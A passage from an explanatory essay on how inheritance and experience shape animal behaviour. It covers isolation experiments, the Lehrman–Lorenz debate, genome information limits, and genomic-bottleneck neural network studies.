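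The monkeys are harder to explain this way, and Heyes and colleagues do not discuss them. If snakes only attracted more attention, monkeys should learn faster about snakes whatever the outcome. Cook and Mineka tested this in an earlier experiment, where the same filmed snakes and flowers signalled a reward, and the monkeys learned about both at fairly similar rates. This result is only suggestive, because the reward task was complex and some wariness of snakes could have cancelled out the benefit of extra attention. *Sinking In* lists a version of this test with infants among its open questions.

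Another possibility is that watching any frightened monkey makes an observer nervous of snakes, just as shock made rats nervous of lights. In the same earlier series, 13 monkeys saw a film in which another monkey was afraid of flowers and calm with snakes. Only 2 became afraid of snakes, fewer than this explanation would predict, although seeing a calm monkey next to a snake may have reassured them.

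The inherited bias probably lies in more than one part of learning. In human fear conditioning, most of the evidence points to attention. In rats, some of the bias is in the reactions to nausea and pain, and some is, more likely than not, in which cues the animal connects with which outcomes. The location doesn't affect the claim that every learner needs bias, because an animal's conclusions depend on what it attends to as well as how it reasons. It matters more for the idea of a scale. A strong expectation reduces the influence of the data, while strong attention increases it, so a single measure of bias strength would combine opposite effects.

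### Song in sparrows

Many songbirds have to learn their songs, and experiments published by the ethologist Peter Marler in 1970 show how much inheritance can control that learning. Marler raised young male white-crowned sparrows in soundproof boxes and played them recordings. Males that heard the song of their own species between about 10 and 50 days of age sang a copy of it months later. The same recordings had little effect before or after this sensitive period. Songs of other species had little effect at any age, and a male that heard both his own species' song and another species' song during the sensitive period learned only his own species' song.

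Some of this bias could come from attention. Marler and Susan Peters made artificial songs from the syllables of two related species, the swamp sparrow and the song sparrow, and arranged them in the rhythms of both. Young swamp sparrows learned the swamp sparrow syllables whatever the rhythm and ignored the song sparrow syllables. In 1980, Robert Dooling and Margaret Searcy found that young swamp sparrows' hearts slow more when they hear their own species' song, the same sign of attention that researchers used with the infants and the snakes.

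But attention can't explain why males that hear no song at all still grow up singing an abnormal song with some features typical of the species. Masakazu Konishi had found that males deafened before they begin to sing produce considerably more abnormal songs. Both groups have the same vocal organ and neither has a model to copy, so the males that can hear must be correcting their own voices against some standard they did not get from another bird. Marler called this rough inherited standard a template, and it is one of the better candidates for a bias that lies deeper than the senses.

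The bias looks stronger when young birds learn from recordings than when they learn from a live adult. In experiments with recordings, it had seemed to exclude the songs of other species. In the 1980s Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich gave young white-crowned sparrows live tutors instead. The birds learned songs after the age of 50 days, and some learned the song of an unrelated finch, so the bias was a preference that enough of the right experience could overcome.

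Song is hard to place on a single scale. A young male has a strong bias, in that he will copy few of the sounds around him, but he also relies on learning, as shown by what happens when he hears nothing. One answer, as with the waggle dance, is to rate the parts separately. White-crowned sparrows sing different dialects in different places, and a male might inherit the general form of the song and learn only the dialect. That division is hard to maintain, though, because isolated males don't get even the general form right without a model.

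## Experience in the development of instincts

The brown-headed cowbird lays its eggs in other species' nests. Browne reports in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* that a young male that has never heard his own species sing still produces a fair approximation of its song. The early ethologists took cases like this as proof that a behaviour was innate, but in 1953 Lehrman argued that they prove much less. If he was right, every instinct may depend partly on experience.

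### What isolation removes

In an isolation experiment, a researcher raises an animal with no chance to learn a behaviour, presents the stimulus that normally triggers it, and watches whether the behaviour appears. For example, *The Emergence of Instinct* mentions that a female rat raised away from all other females still builds a nest and grooms her young.

But even a rat alone in a cage handles food, droppings and bedding every day, and this may teach it how to carry and pile things. In 1950 Bernard Riess had raised rats on powdered food over a mesh floor, so that they had nothing to pick up. When he gave them strips of paper at breeding time, they built no nests, and Lehrman used the result against Lorenz. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt then pointed out that Riess had moved the rats to a strange cage for the test, where any rat explores before it does anything else. He tested similar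 rats in their home cages, and many of them built nests, though clumsily. Some made the patting movements that finish a nest wall before they had built one. The rats seem to have needed practice to put the movements in the right order, but not to make them.

Lehrman also liked an explanation of pecking by the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos through the shell. The embryo's heartbeat makes its head bob, and Kuo thought that pecking after hatching was a continuation of this movement. As Browne notes, this would make it a coincidence that pecking gets the chick fed. Kuo's explanation also implies that all newly hatched birds should peck, since every bird embryo has a heartbeat, but newly hatched songbirds open their mouths and wait to be fed.

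The two camps met in Paris in 1954. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024), which introduces a translation of the exchange, describes how Lorenz cited Paul Weiss's work on salamanders. Weiss had moved limb buds to other parts of the body, and the limbs that grew there kept their original pattern of movement. J. B. S. Haldane compared genes to the flame that makes paper burn. Theodore Schneirla, Lehrman's former supervisor, answered that burning also depends on the paper, how it was prepared, and the air. Schneirla and Lehrman gave examples of experience that affects development without being learning in the usual sense, such as the ways an animal stimulates itself.

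Tinbergen, who founded ethology with Lorenz, came to agree with Lehrman. By 1963 he held that the result of an isolation experiment "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If an isolated rat builds a nest, the experiment shows only that the rat did not need the company of other rats to do so.

### Lorenz on where the information came from

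In 1965, as Browne recounts, Lorenz gave up part of his position and accepted that no behaviour is itself innate, because every behaviour develops with the help of an environment. He held instead that some of the information in a behaviour could be innate. Lorenz thought a behaviour could come to suit an animal's surroundings in only two ways. Either the individual learned about its surroundings, or natural selection had shaped its ancestors to suit them.

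The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with calluses. People who work with their hands get calluses on their palms where the skin rubs, so the calluses carry information that came from rubbing. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will press on the ground. Nothing has rubbed there yet, so the information must have come from earlier ostriches.

In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, Lorenz (1965) says that a species gains information by a procedure almost identical to induction and stores it in its genes. Turney's scale contrasts bias with data, but on Lorenz's view an inherited bias is largely a summary of older data, gathered as earlier members of the species died or failed to breed.

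Lehrman's point about isolation is then much weaker. Lorenz only needed to remove experience that could have taught the animal what its behaviour shows it knows. One of Browne's examples, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, comes close to removing such experience without a laboratory. Female sticklebacks, which are small fish, court males with red bellies. In one river system on the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-west United States, the males have been black for about 8,000 years. Given a choice, the local females still picked a red male five times out of six. They can't have learned this preference from the local males. They might have a general liking for red, perhaps because some of their food is red, but that liking would need explaining too.

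Lorenz was more careful about interpreting failures. He wrote that an isolated animal may fail to perform a behaviour because it had no chance to learn it, but also because the researcher withheld "building stones" that its body needs to grow properly, or left out the situation that triggers the behaviour. *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (Senchuk, 1986) quotes the passage.

A recent experiment on ants shows how easily the trigger can go missing. Many insects head for dark objects, but earlier tests had found no such tendency in the Japanese carpenter ant. Notomi, Dobata and colleagues (2025), in *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates*, put 19 of these ants in an arena with a black rectangle on the wall and ran each one three times in each condition. On a dry floor they went in all directions. On a scale where 0 means random headings and 1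 means identical ones, they scored 0.19. In water they swam for the rectangle and scored 0.95. Walking upside down brought out the same response in other ants. An hour's rest after swimming, the ants were as indifferent on dry ground as before, so water had switched the response on without teaching them anything lasting. (They were wild foragers, so the experiment can't rule out that they had learned the response earlier.)

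A parent's experience can be a third source of information, in addition to Lorenz's two, which are selection over many generations and the individual's own experience. Water fleas grow defensive armour when they detect chemical traces of predators. If a mother has grown armour, her offspring grow it too, even if they detect no traces themselves. She passes on the information through signals other than changes in the genes.

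Senchuk raises a harder problem with an imaginary chicken. Suppose red spots form inside its eggshell only when the weather outside is within a certain range. The embryo learns to peck at the spots, and after hatching it pecks at red seeds. A researcher who keeps newly hatched chicks away from seeds will see them peck correctly the first time they are given some, and will conclude that they inherited the information. Lorenz could account for learning inside the egg with what he jokingly called an "innate schoolmarm", an inherited arrangement that makes sure the animal learns the right thing. But suppose the same weather also makes red seeds plentiful. The embryo has then learned something about its own surroundings, which the researcher's test would not detect. Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched, but ducks provide a more realistic one.

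### Ducklings that hear themselves

A mallard hen calls her ducklings out of the nest soon after they hatch. Ducklings prefer the mallard hen's call to those of other birds, even if they were incubated alone in a soundproof box. Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings begin to call while they are still in the egg, so even an isolated embryo hears its own calls.

To remove this experience, Gottlieb operated on embryos shortly before hatching and coated the membranes of the voice organ with surgical glue to keep the embryos silent. After hatching, each duckling could approach one of two loudspeakers playing different calls. *Developmental and dynamic systems*, a recent review, states that silencing the embryos eliminated the preference for the parent's call. In Gottlieb's own reports, however, the silenced ducklings were less selective and had particular trouble telling a mallard hen's call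 from a chicken's, but they still showed some interest in the right call.

Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, found that the embryo develops the normal preference only if it hears the ducklings' contact call at four notes a second, close to the rate of the hen's own call. The usual variation in the sounds also mattered.

When Gottlieb played a chicken's call to the silenced embryos, they preferred that call after hatching. In 1991 he reported that embryos which had also heard duckling calls did not develop this preference. Hearing duckling calls therefore seems both to tune the duckling's ear to the mother duck's call and to protect it from learning the call of another species.

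Ducks are probably not unusual in responding to sound before they hatch. *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners* reports that embryos of very different birds, including quail, penguins and fairy-wrens, responded more strongly to calls of their own species. They also responded less as a sound was repeated, which is one of the simplest forms of learning. An experiment that isolates birds from the day they hatch cannot exclude learning that happened in the egg.

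### Needing an experience and learning from it

The ducklings learned the hen's call if learning means any lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, but that definition can also include changes caused by a blow to the head. A stricter test is to change the experience and see whether the form of the behaviour changes to match. Developmental biologists call an influence instructive if it passes this test and permissive if development merely can't continue without it.

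Warmth is permissive for a chick's pecking. An egg that gets too cold produces no chick, but a half-degree difference between eggs doesn't change what the chicks peck at. In many turtles, though, nest temperature determines a hatchling's sex, and so whether it will court as a male or a female when it is an adult. Temperature then determines which of two inherited patterns develops, but not what either pattern contains.

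Information theory gives a way to count this. Let $B$ be the behaviour an animal shows and $E$ its experience. The information that experience supplies about behaviour is

$$I(E;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid E)$$

where $H(B)$ is how uncertain we are about the behaviour, in bits, and $H(B \mid E)$ is how uncertain we still are once we know the experience. Suppose sparrows have eight equally common dialects and each male copies the one he hears. We start with three bits of uncertainty, since $2^3 = 8$, and knowing what he heard removes all of it, so experience supplies three bits. If nest temperature makes half of a turtle population male and half female, it supplies one. Among chicks that hatch, the warmth of the egg supplies none, although every one of them would have died without it.

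A weakness of this measure is that it depends on the range of experiences, even when the ducklings are the same. In the wild, nearly all mallard embryos hear the same thing, so knowing what an embryo heard doesn't help predict which call it will follow, and $I$ is about zero. In a laboratory where half the silenced embryos hear duckling calls and half hear a chicken, $I$ could be as high as one bit.

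Much of the quarrel between Lehrman and Lorenz seems to arise because they asked different questions. Lorenz wanted to know how an animal comes to suit its normal surroundings. For that question, the duckling's own voice adds no information about the world, because inheritance produces the voice. Lehrman wanted to know how behaviour develops, and for that question the voice is a cause that researchers can remove. Kohn compares the two projects to drawing a map and finding a route. Both men can be right about the duckling, which learns something from its own inherited voice.

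Other influences are more plainly permissive. Before a young mammal opens its eyes, waves of activity sweep across its retinas, and without them the connections from the two eyes do not separate properly in the brain. The waves contain no picture of anything the animal will see. Social contact can also be permissive. Gottlieb's laboratory found that ducklings came to prefer the sight of a familiar mallard hen only if they could mix with other mallard ducklings, which look very little like her. Mixing with chicks or with ducklings of another species did not produce the preference.

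Sound can affect an embryo without obviously teaching it anything. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* describes an experiment that took two eggs from each of 44 gull nests and incubated them artificially. One embryo from each pair heard recordings of parents that called to each other often, and the other heard recordings of quieter parents. The embryos that heard more calling took longer to develop. Experience caused this delay, but the delay does not reproduce anything the embryos heard.

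### Practice and the gull chick's aim

Gull chicks beg by pecking at a parent's bill, a textbook instinct of classical ethology. Jack Hailman studied this behaviour in laughing gulls and published the results in 1967 as *The Ontogeny of an Instinct*. He showed chicks painted cards and model heads and counted their pecks. Newly hatched chicks pecked at the right sort of object the first time they saw it, but only about a third of their pecks hit the target. Two days later, more than three-quarters did. Some of this improvement came from standing more steadily, but chicks kept in the dark, where they couldn't practise, improved less.

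At first, laughing gull chicks pecked about as readily at a model of a herring gull, which has a differently coloured bill, as at a model of their own species. After about a week in the nest, they strongly preferred the model of their own species. A newly hatched chick seems to respond to little more than a narrow, brightly coloured upright object that moves from side to side. A parent's bill fits that description, and the parent also brings food, so the chick can learn what else a parent looks like.

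A chick's pecking may improve without the chick learning from its misses. In 1956 Eckhard Hess fitted newly hatched chickens with hoods containing prisms that shifted everything they saw about seven degrees to one side. Over the next few days their pecks bunched more tightly, as in ordinary chicks, but in the wrong place. The chicks were becoming more consistent without using their misses to correct their aim. P. J. Rossi reported in 1968 that chicks can partly adapt to such a shift, so Hess's result may depend on the procedure. Hailman's finding is therefore good evidence that practice and feeding refine the gull's instinct, but weaker evidence about how they do so.

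### Burrows, webs and worms

Burrowing mice are among the best evidence for Lorenz's view. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and a second tunnel that stops just short of the surface, through which they can burst out if a snake comes in. Their close relatives the deer mice dig only a short tunnel and a nest. Zador's 2019 essay *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* points out that pups of one species raised by foster mothers of the other still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

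Crosses between the two species can rule out an influence from the womb, which fostering can't. Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra mated hybrids back to deer mice and reported in 2013 that the length of the entrance tunnel depended on three regions of the genome, and that whether the mice dug an escape tunnel depended on a fourth. Littermates share a womb and a nest, so if their digging differs with the DNA they carry, neither the womb nor the nest can explain the difference.

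These experiments, though, show only where the difference between the two burrows comes from. Pups of both species scrabble at the floor, feel soil give way and bump into walls. These experiences might be necessary for digging any burrow, but because both species have them, comparing the burrows can't show whether they are. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the escape tunnel does not come from experience, but they don't show that a mouse could dig one without ever having used its paws.

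An orb-weaver builds its first web without having watched another spider, in a fixed order of frame, spokes and sticky spiral. Researchers have kept young spiders in tubes too narrow for a web and released them later, and the spiders built much the same webs as others of their age despite having had no practice. They still relied on feedback as they built, since a spider feels for the threads already in place before it attaches the next one. An animal could hardly build anything without such feedback. It is a kind of experience, but the spider uses it to find its place in the web rather than to learn what a web should look like.

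In the 1920s, Leonard Carmichael tried to remove even the experience of moving. He raised salamander embryos in a drug that kept them still while their nervous systems developed. When he took them out of the drug, they swam, apparently just like salamanders that had been moving throughout development. The drug did not stop growth or chemical signals, and it may not have stopped all nervous activity, but the salamanders could swim in a coordinated way without having practised in the egg or out of it.

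The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, is the animal that looks most like a machine built from a plan. Nearly every adult has the same 302 nerve cells, and biologists can name each one and say roughly what it connects to. Their wiring still varies. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet, Mei Zhen and colleagues published maps of the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages, and about 40% of the connections between pairs of cells differed from worm to worm. Most of the connections that differed were weak. The worms had also lived in the same conditions, so the differences came largely from chance events in development rather than from inheritance or learning.

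Even uniform wiring wouldn't make the worm's behaviour pure instinct. A worm that has gone hungry in the presence of salt will later avoid salt, which it normally seeks out. It can learn by changing how strongly its cells influence each other, without changing its wiring.

### Teaching a mouse not to run

The example of the hungry worm raises a different question from those about isolation, because learning can change even a behaviour that developed without it. In an experiment on mice, researchers traced such a change through the brain.

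A dark disc that expands overhead looks like a bird of prey coming down, and a mouse that has never seen one runs for shelter. In *Overwriting an instinct* (2025), Mederos, Blakely and colleagues taught mice not to run. They put a barrier between the mouse and its shelter and showed it a series of discs, at first faint and then darker, and nothing bad happened. After they removed the barrier, the mouse rarely ran from the six to ten full-contrast discs they showed it.

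The barrier made a great deal of difference. With the shelter open, mice often kept running through many presentations and took several days to stop. A mouse already in its shelter learns little about what the shadow would have done, just as a bird that avoids red berries never finds out that they have become safe. The number of lessons it takes to overcome this instinct therefore depends partly on whether the instinct lets the animal collect the evidence, which makes the number hard to use as a measure of bias strength.

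Mederos and colleagues then used light to switch off particular groups of nerve cells in genetically modified mice. They concentrated on areas of the visual cortex beyond the one that first receives signals from the eyes.

| When the researchers switched the cells off | Cells affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | Higher visual cortex | Mice ran as usual |
| During training | Higher visual cortex | Mice failed to learn and kept running |
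| After training | Higher visual cortex | Mice still stayed put |
| During training | Only the cortex's links to the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus | Mice failed to learn |
| During training | Only the cortex's links to the superior colliculus | Mice learned normally |
| After training | The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus itself | Mice ran again |

The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, drives the escape. The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small, mostly inhibitory region, can suppress the colliculus. The cortex evidently trains this region and is no longer needed once learning is complete. During training, the cells that receive the cortex's signals become more responsive to the looming disc. Other cells normally inhibit them, and learning weakens that inhibition through endocannabinoids, the brain's own counterparts of the active substances in cannabis. When the researchers blocked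 these chemicals in the region, mice did not learn.

Each comparison used only about six to fifteen mice per group, but the researchers silenced the crucial pathway in more than one way and got the same result.

The trained mice still had the escape instinct but had learned to suppress it, so "overwriting" is a slightly misleading word for what the researchers found. The mice ran again as soon as the light shut down the inhibitory region, and stopped running when the light went off. The researchers also suppressed the escape in six untrained mice by activating the right cells. A mutation that made those cells more active from birth could presumably do the same, and mice would then inherit the calm they otherwise have to learn, through the same circuit. Turney had this kind of route from learning to instinct in mind, although nobody has shown that evolution has taken it here.

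Inherited preferences can also persist after learning. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, tested 88 genetically distinct lines of fruit fly in small mazes with three arms, one of them lit green. Flies that were never shocked spent 29.9% of their time on green, a little under the third expected by chance. Flies that were shocked there spent 23.3%. But lines that liked green more to begin with also tended to spend more time on it after shocks, so learning had shifted the inherited preference without erasing it. Since green was always in the same arm, some flies may have learned to avoid the place rather than the colour.

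### Which version survives

If warmth and food count as experience, every instinct trivially depends on it. The ducklings show that an individual's own experience can also partly shape the form of a behaviour that had passed the standard test for innateness, so passing that test proves less than Lorenz hoped. But there is no good reason to conclude that experience shapes the form of every instinct. Nobody has found an experience that, if changed, would make an oldfield mouse leave out its escape tunnel or a spider spin another species' web. Such an experience may exist, but after Carmichael's salamanders, the burden of proof seems to be on anyone who thinks it does.

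On Turney's scale, a pure instinct would also have to be unaffected by data that arrive after the behaviour has formed, so neither version quite fits. Even if a spider built its first web without drawing on experience, web-building would not qualify, because orb-weavers change the proportions of their webs after building and hunting for a while. The best-supported version is therefore that later experience can modify most instincts, at least in vertebrates. Jonathan Wolpaw, using fruit juice as a reward, trained monkeys to strengthen or weaken even a reflex that runs through the spinal cord.

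The exceptions tend to be parts of behaviours. In the 1940s Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs and newts by 180 degrees. When a fly appeared above one of these frogs, the frog struck downwards and missed, and it went on doing so for as long as Sperry kept it. The connection between a place on the retina and the direction of the strike is apparently pure instinct in Turney's sense. Feeding as a whole isn't, because frogs and toads can learn to leave bees alone after being stung.

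## How much behaviour a genome can specify

Whatever a frog inherits about aiming at flies must fit in its genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. Zador worked out how little in the 2019 essay that also describes the burrowing mice.

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, and Zador allows each of them 1,000 synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. To record where a single synapse leads, we have to pick out one neuron from $10^{11}$, which takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A list of every synapse's target therefore takes

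$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

or about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold a list of every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, so identifying one takes about nine bits, and it has only about 7,000 synapses. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put its genome at about 100 million nucleotides, thousands of times more than such a list needs.

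| | Neurons | Synapses | Bits to list the wiring | Bits the genome can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 7,000 | 63,000 | 200 million |
| Human | $10^{11}$ | $10^{14}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 6 billion |

The worm's genome has room for a list of the worm's neural connections, but it may not contain one. Genetically identical worms differ in many of their weaker connections, so at least those are probably not listed.

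The human genome would still be too small to list the brain's connections under other assumptions. If each neuron could connect only to 10,000 neighbours, 14 bits per synapse would be enough, but the list would still be over 200,000 times too long. Even a genome the size of the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times as large as ours, would be about 15,000 times too small. The useful part of the human genome may also be much smaller than the whole. A comment on the forum post *evolution could encode the brain in dna* estimates it at 80% of our DNA if any biochemical activity counts, or about 8% if only the parts conserved by natural selection count.

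### Why the rest need not be learned

It is tempting to conclude that experience has to supply whatever the genome can't hold. The biologist Paul Ehrlich reached a similar conclusion from the number of genes. A review of the psychologist Gary Marcus's book *The Birth of the Mind* describes Ehrlich's "gene shortage" argument, which is that about 30,000 human genes are too few to account for the complexity of the brain. Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, cite the Human Genome Project, along with twin studies and other evidence, for their view that the environment programs most interesting human behaviour into the brain. (They accept that genes and environment interact in everything a person does.)

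Marcus replies that genes are not a blueprint with one entry for each part. An example in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) is the gene pax-6. Its protein switches on other genes, which switch on others, until about 2,500 genes are working together to build an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring activated pax-6 in a fruit fly's antenna, an extra eye grew there. Because genes work in combination, their number is a poor guide to what they can build. Twenty genes, each either on or off, could distinguish about a million kinds of cell.

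Zador's count of bits is a better measure than a count of genes, but it doesn't support Ehrlich's conclusion either. The figure of $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits is the information needed to list a wiring diagram that has no pattern. But a single rule, such as connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, can wire a network of any size. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) starts from a larger figure, $10^{22}$ bits, which allows a yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of neurons. It also argues that passing on the mechanisms by which neurons form connections takes much less information than passing on the network.

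A short rule can also have very complicated results. Another comment on the forum post mentions a Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with only five internal states and two symbols. Its rules can be specified in about 46 bits, but it runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

The genome does limit which wiring diagrams are possible at birth. Six billion bits can distinguish at most $2^{6 \times 10^9}$ genomes, while Zador's figures allow about $2^{3.7 \times 10^{15}}$ wiring diagrams, so nearly all of those diagrams are impossible at birth. In Rendell's terms this is an enormous exclusive bias, like that of the animal that could form only 1,296 rules about berries. But it restricts only the starting point, because experience changes synapses. Zador thinks the restriction may be useful because it favours general wiring rules over ones that suit a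 single situation. He cites the lungfish's larger genome as a sign that ours could have been larger, but this is weak evidence because much of a very large genome may do nothing.

Chance also accounts for some of the detail in a brain. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares a genome to a generative model, such as a program that has learned from pictures of horses and can produce new ones that all differ in their details. Mitchell and Cheney prefer this to comparing a genome to a recipe, which leaves much to the chemistry and physics of baking, so that no two cakes are identical. Both comparisons imply that some of a brain's connections are accidents of growth, and a random connection takes as many bits to record as a learned one. Subtracting the genome's bits from the brain's therefore doesn't tell us how much an animal has learned.

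Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, arguing from how quickly abilities appear rather than from the genome's capacity. A colt can walk within hours, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. Zador doubts that even a very clever learning method could produce such abilities in the time available. But these are only examples, and nobody has measured what share of all behaviour is innate. Early abilities may also be learned before birth, as the ducklings that heard themselves in the egg showed. The argument is strongest for abilities like the spider's, which an embryo has no obvious way to practise.

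Animals can also inherit a framework for learning. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, a map of the space forms in the hippocampus, with particular cells active in particular places. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but what is on the map depends on where the pup goes.

### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

A grid of neurons is easy to specify but doesn't do anything very interesting. Shuvaev and Lachi, with Alexei Koulakov and Zador, asked whether a short description could produce a network that performs a specific task without training.

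The method uses a large network to perform the task and represent the brain. Much smaller networks, one or two for each layer of connections, represent the genome. A small network takes in two labels, one for the neuron that sends a signal and one for the neuron that receives it, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the complete wiring for that layer.

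The labels are strings of 0s and 1s, which stand for the absence or presence of molecular tags on a neuron. In a network that reads handwritten digits, each label is ten bits long. For an input neuron, five bits give the horizontal position of its pixel and five give the vertical position, so the small network can use the fact that nearby pixels often matter in similar ways.

Training has three steps:

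1. Start the large network with random connection strengths and train it on the task for a short time.
2. Train the small networks to reproduce the strengths that the large network has reached. They can only do so roughly, because they have far fewer adjustable numbers.
3. Replace the large network's strengths with the small networks' versions, and return to training on the task.

For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network on 10,000 images in each round and ran 500 rounds. They then tested a large network built entirely from the small networks' output, before it had any training of its own. In mathematical terms, the aim is to find the genome $G$ that minimises

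$$J = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

where $E_0(G)$ is the network's error before training, $H(G)$ is the size of the genome, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. In practice, the researchers chose a size and minimised the error.

The table gives the results for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. Both tasks have ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Task | Adjustable numbers in the large network | Adjustable numbers in the small networks | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
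|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated strengths among the connections for the digit task, the network's score before training fell to chance. Its ability therefore depended on which neurons had strong connections, not just on the mix of strengths. The method also worked for two video games. In one, BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well as a trained one from its first game.

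Results on new tasks were mixed. Small networks that encoded digit recognition didn't help with pictures of clothing, and the network they generated learned slightly more slowly than one with random strengths. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked much better. Directly copying a trained photograph network cut the training needed for house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, and a generated network did just as well with 92 times fewer inherited values. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. But transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting at random, so the early layers seem to contain features that many images share, while the late layers seem to contain answers to a particular task.

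Compression also helped a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah. Ordinary networks often learned to move it forward by tumbling or sliding on its back, while networks compressed 4.9-fold made it run normally. When gravity was 50% stronger, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. The ordinary networks improved much more slowly because tumbling and sliding no longer worked well.

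Shuvaev and colleagues were surprised to find that a good inherited start did not help a network trained on photographs learn its own task any faster. The network began with a higher score, then improved at the same rate as any other network that had reached that score. Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks, by contrast, gave no usable answers at the start but learned about ten times faster. Inheritance can therefore supply an ability or speed up learning, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other.

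A network that reads 94% of digits correctly without training resembles an animal with an instinct, but its connections are as open to change as any other network's. In Turney's terms, its bias has the right direction but little strength. An animal could likewise be born with a complete behaviour that a little experience would change, so early competence is not evidence of a strong bias.

### How far the algorithm resembles evolution

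The most obvious objection to the algorithm, which Shuvaev and colleagues raise themselves, is that its second step puts what the large network has learned directly into the genome, as in Lamarck's theory. They argue that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution and compare it to the Baldwin effect. The experiment is still good evidence that short descriptions of useful networks exist, but it doesn't show that natural selection could find them.

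The compression is also less impressive because ordinary networks have many redundant connections. Other researchers have removed 90% of the connections from some networks with almost no loss of accuracy. Even 3,500-fold compression is far short of the 600,000-fold gap in Zador's calculation. However, the smallest possible genome in this scheme grows very slowly with brain size, because 37 tags are enough to give each of $10^{11}$ neurons a different label. We don't know whether a genome that small could specify a useful brain of that size.

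*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the algorithm that encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value. This is closer to real development, which leaves some connections to chance.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to connect repeated modules. In the harder task, the large network receives a stream of 0s and 1s and must output whether the last few digits contain an odd or an even number of 1s. Each time it learns to do this for one number of digits, the researchers add a copy of the first module to handle the next. The copies are identical inside, but each has 80 neurons, so there are 6,400 possible links from one module to the next. Ordinary training adjusts each link separately. The alternative is to train a small network that takes the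 sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module number as inputs and outputs the strength of the link.

Both methods produced networks that could handle 40 digits. As the task got longer, the small network needed hardly any more adjustable numbers, whereas ordinary training needed thousands more for each module. The small network did this largely by reusing a pattern, so the links between one pair of modules correlated at 0.67 to 0.90 with those between another, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under ordinary training. The generated networks also coped better with random changes to their links when the modules were small. But some of the small networks were slow to start learning, and the savings were limited for small modules. The experiment doesn't test innate ability, because the large network's output connections still needed training.

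Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, avoided the Lamarckian step by using simulated evolution. Their small network takes in the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. It wired simulated animals, one of them loosely based on a fish, that had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light while their nervous systems grew. Networks evolved at only the youngest or the oldest age generally failed at other ages. Those evolved at three ages often worked throughout development, including at ages not used in their evolution, though they followed stripes more reliably than they found the light. The behaviours are simple, and the researchers decided in advance when and where new neurons would appear. But in these examples, an inherited rule keeps behaviour working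 at every age as the nervous system changes.

### Evidence from real wiring

Researchers have also tested whether the wiring of real brains is useful before training. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) turned maps of the connections between 90 brain regions in 524 newborns into networks, one per baby. They kept each network's internal connections fixed and trained only its output on a standard test with number sequences. The newborn networks did better than randomly rewired versions by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. How long the baby had spent in the womb made almost no difference.

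But an artificial Watts–Strogatz network of the same size did at least as well. This kind of network starts as a ring of points connected to their neighbours, and some of the links are then redirected at random. That rule is very short, so the result fits the idea that useful wiring can be specified with little information. It is not evidence that the newborn maps contain knowledge of anything in particular, although maps of only 90 regions are probably too coarse to show it.

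Researchers have much finer wiring maps for fruit flies. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares the fly's measured wiring with randomised versions on visual tasks. Versions that kept the total amount of wiring and the mix of long and short connections came close to the performance of the real wiring but never matched it. So general rules about length account for much of the performance, and the exact wiring adds some more.

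### How much room there is for instincts

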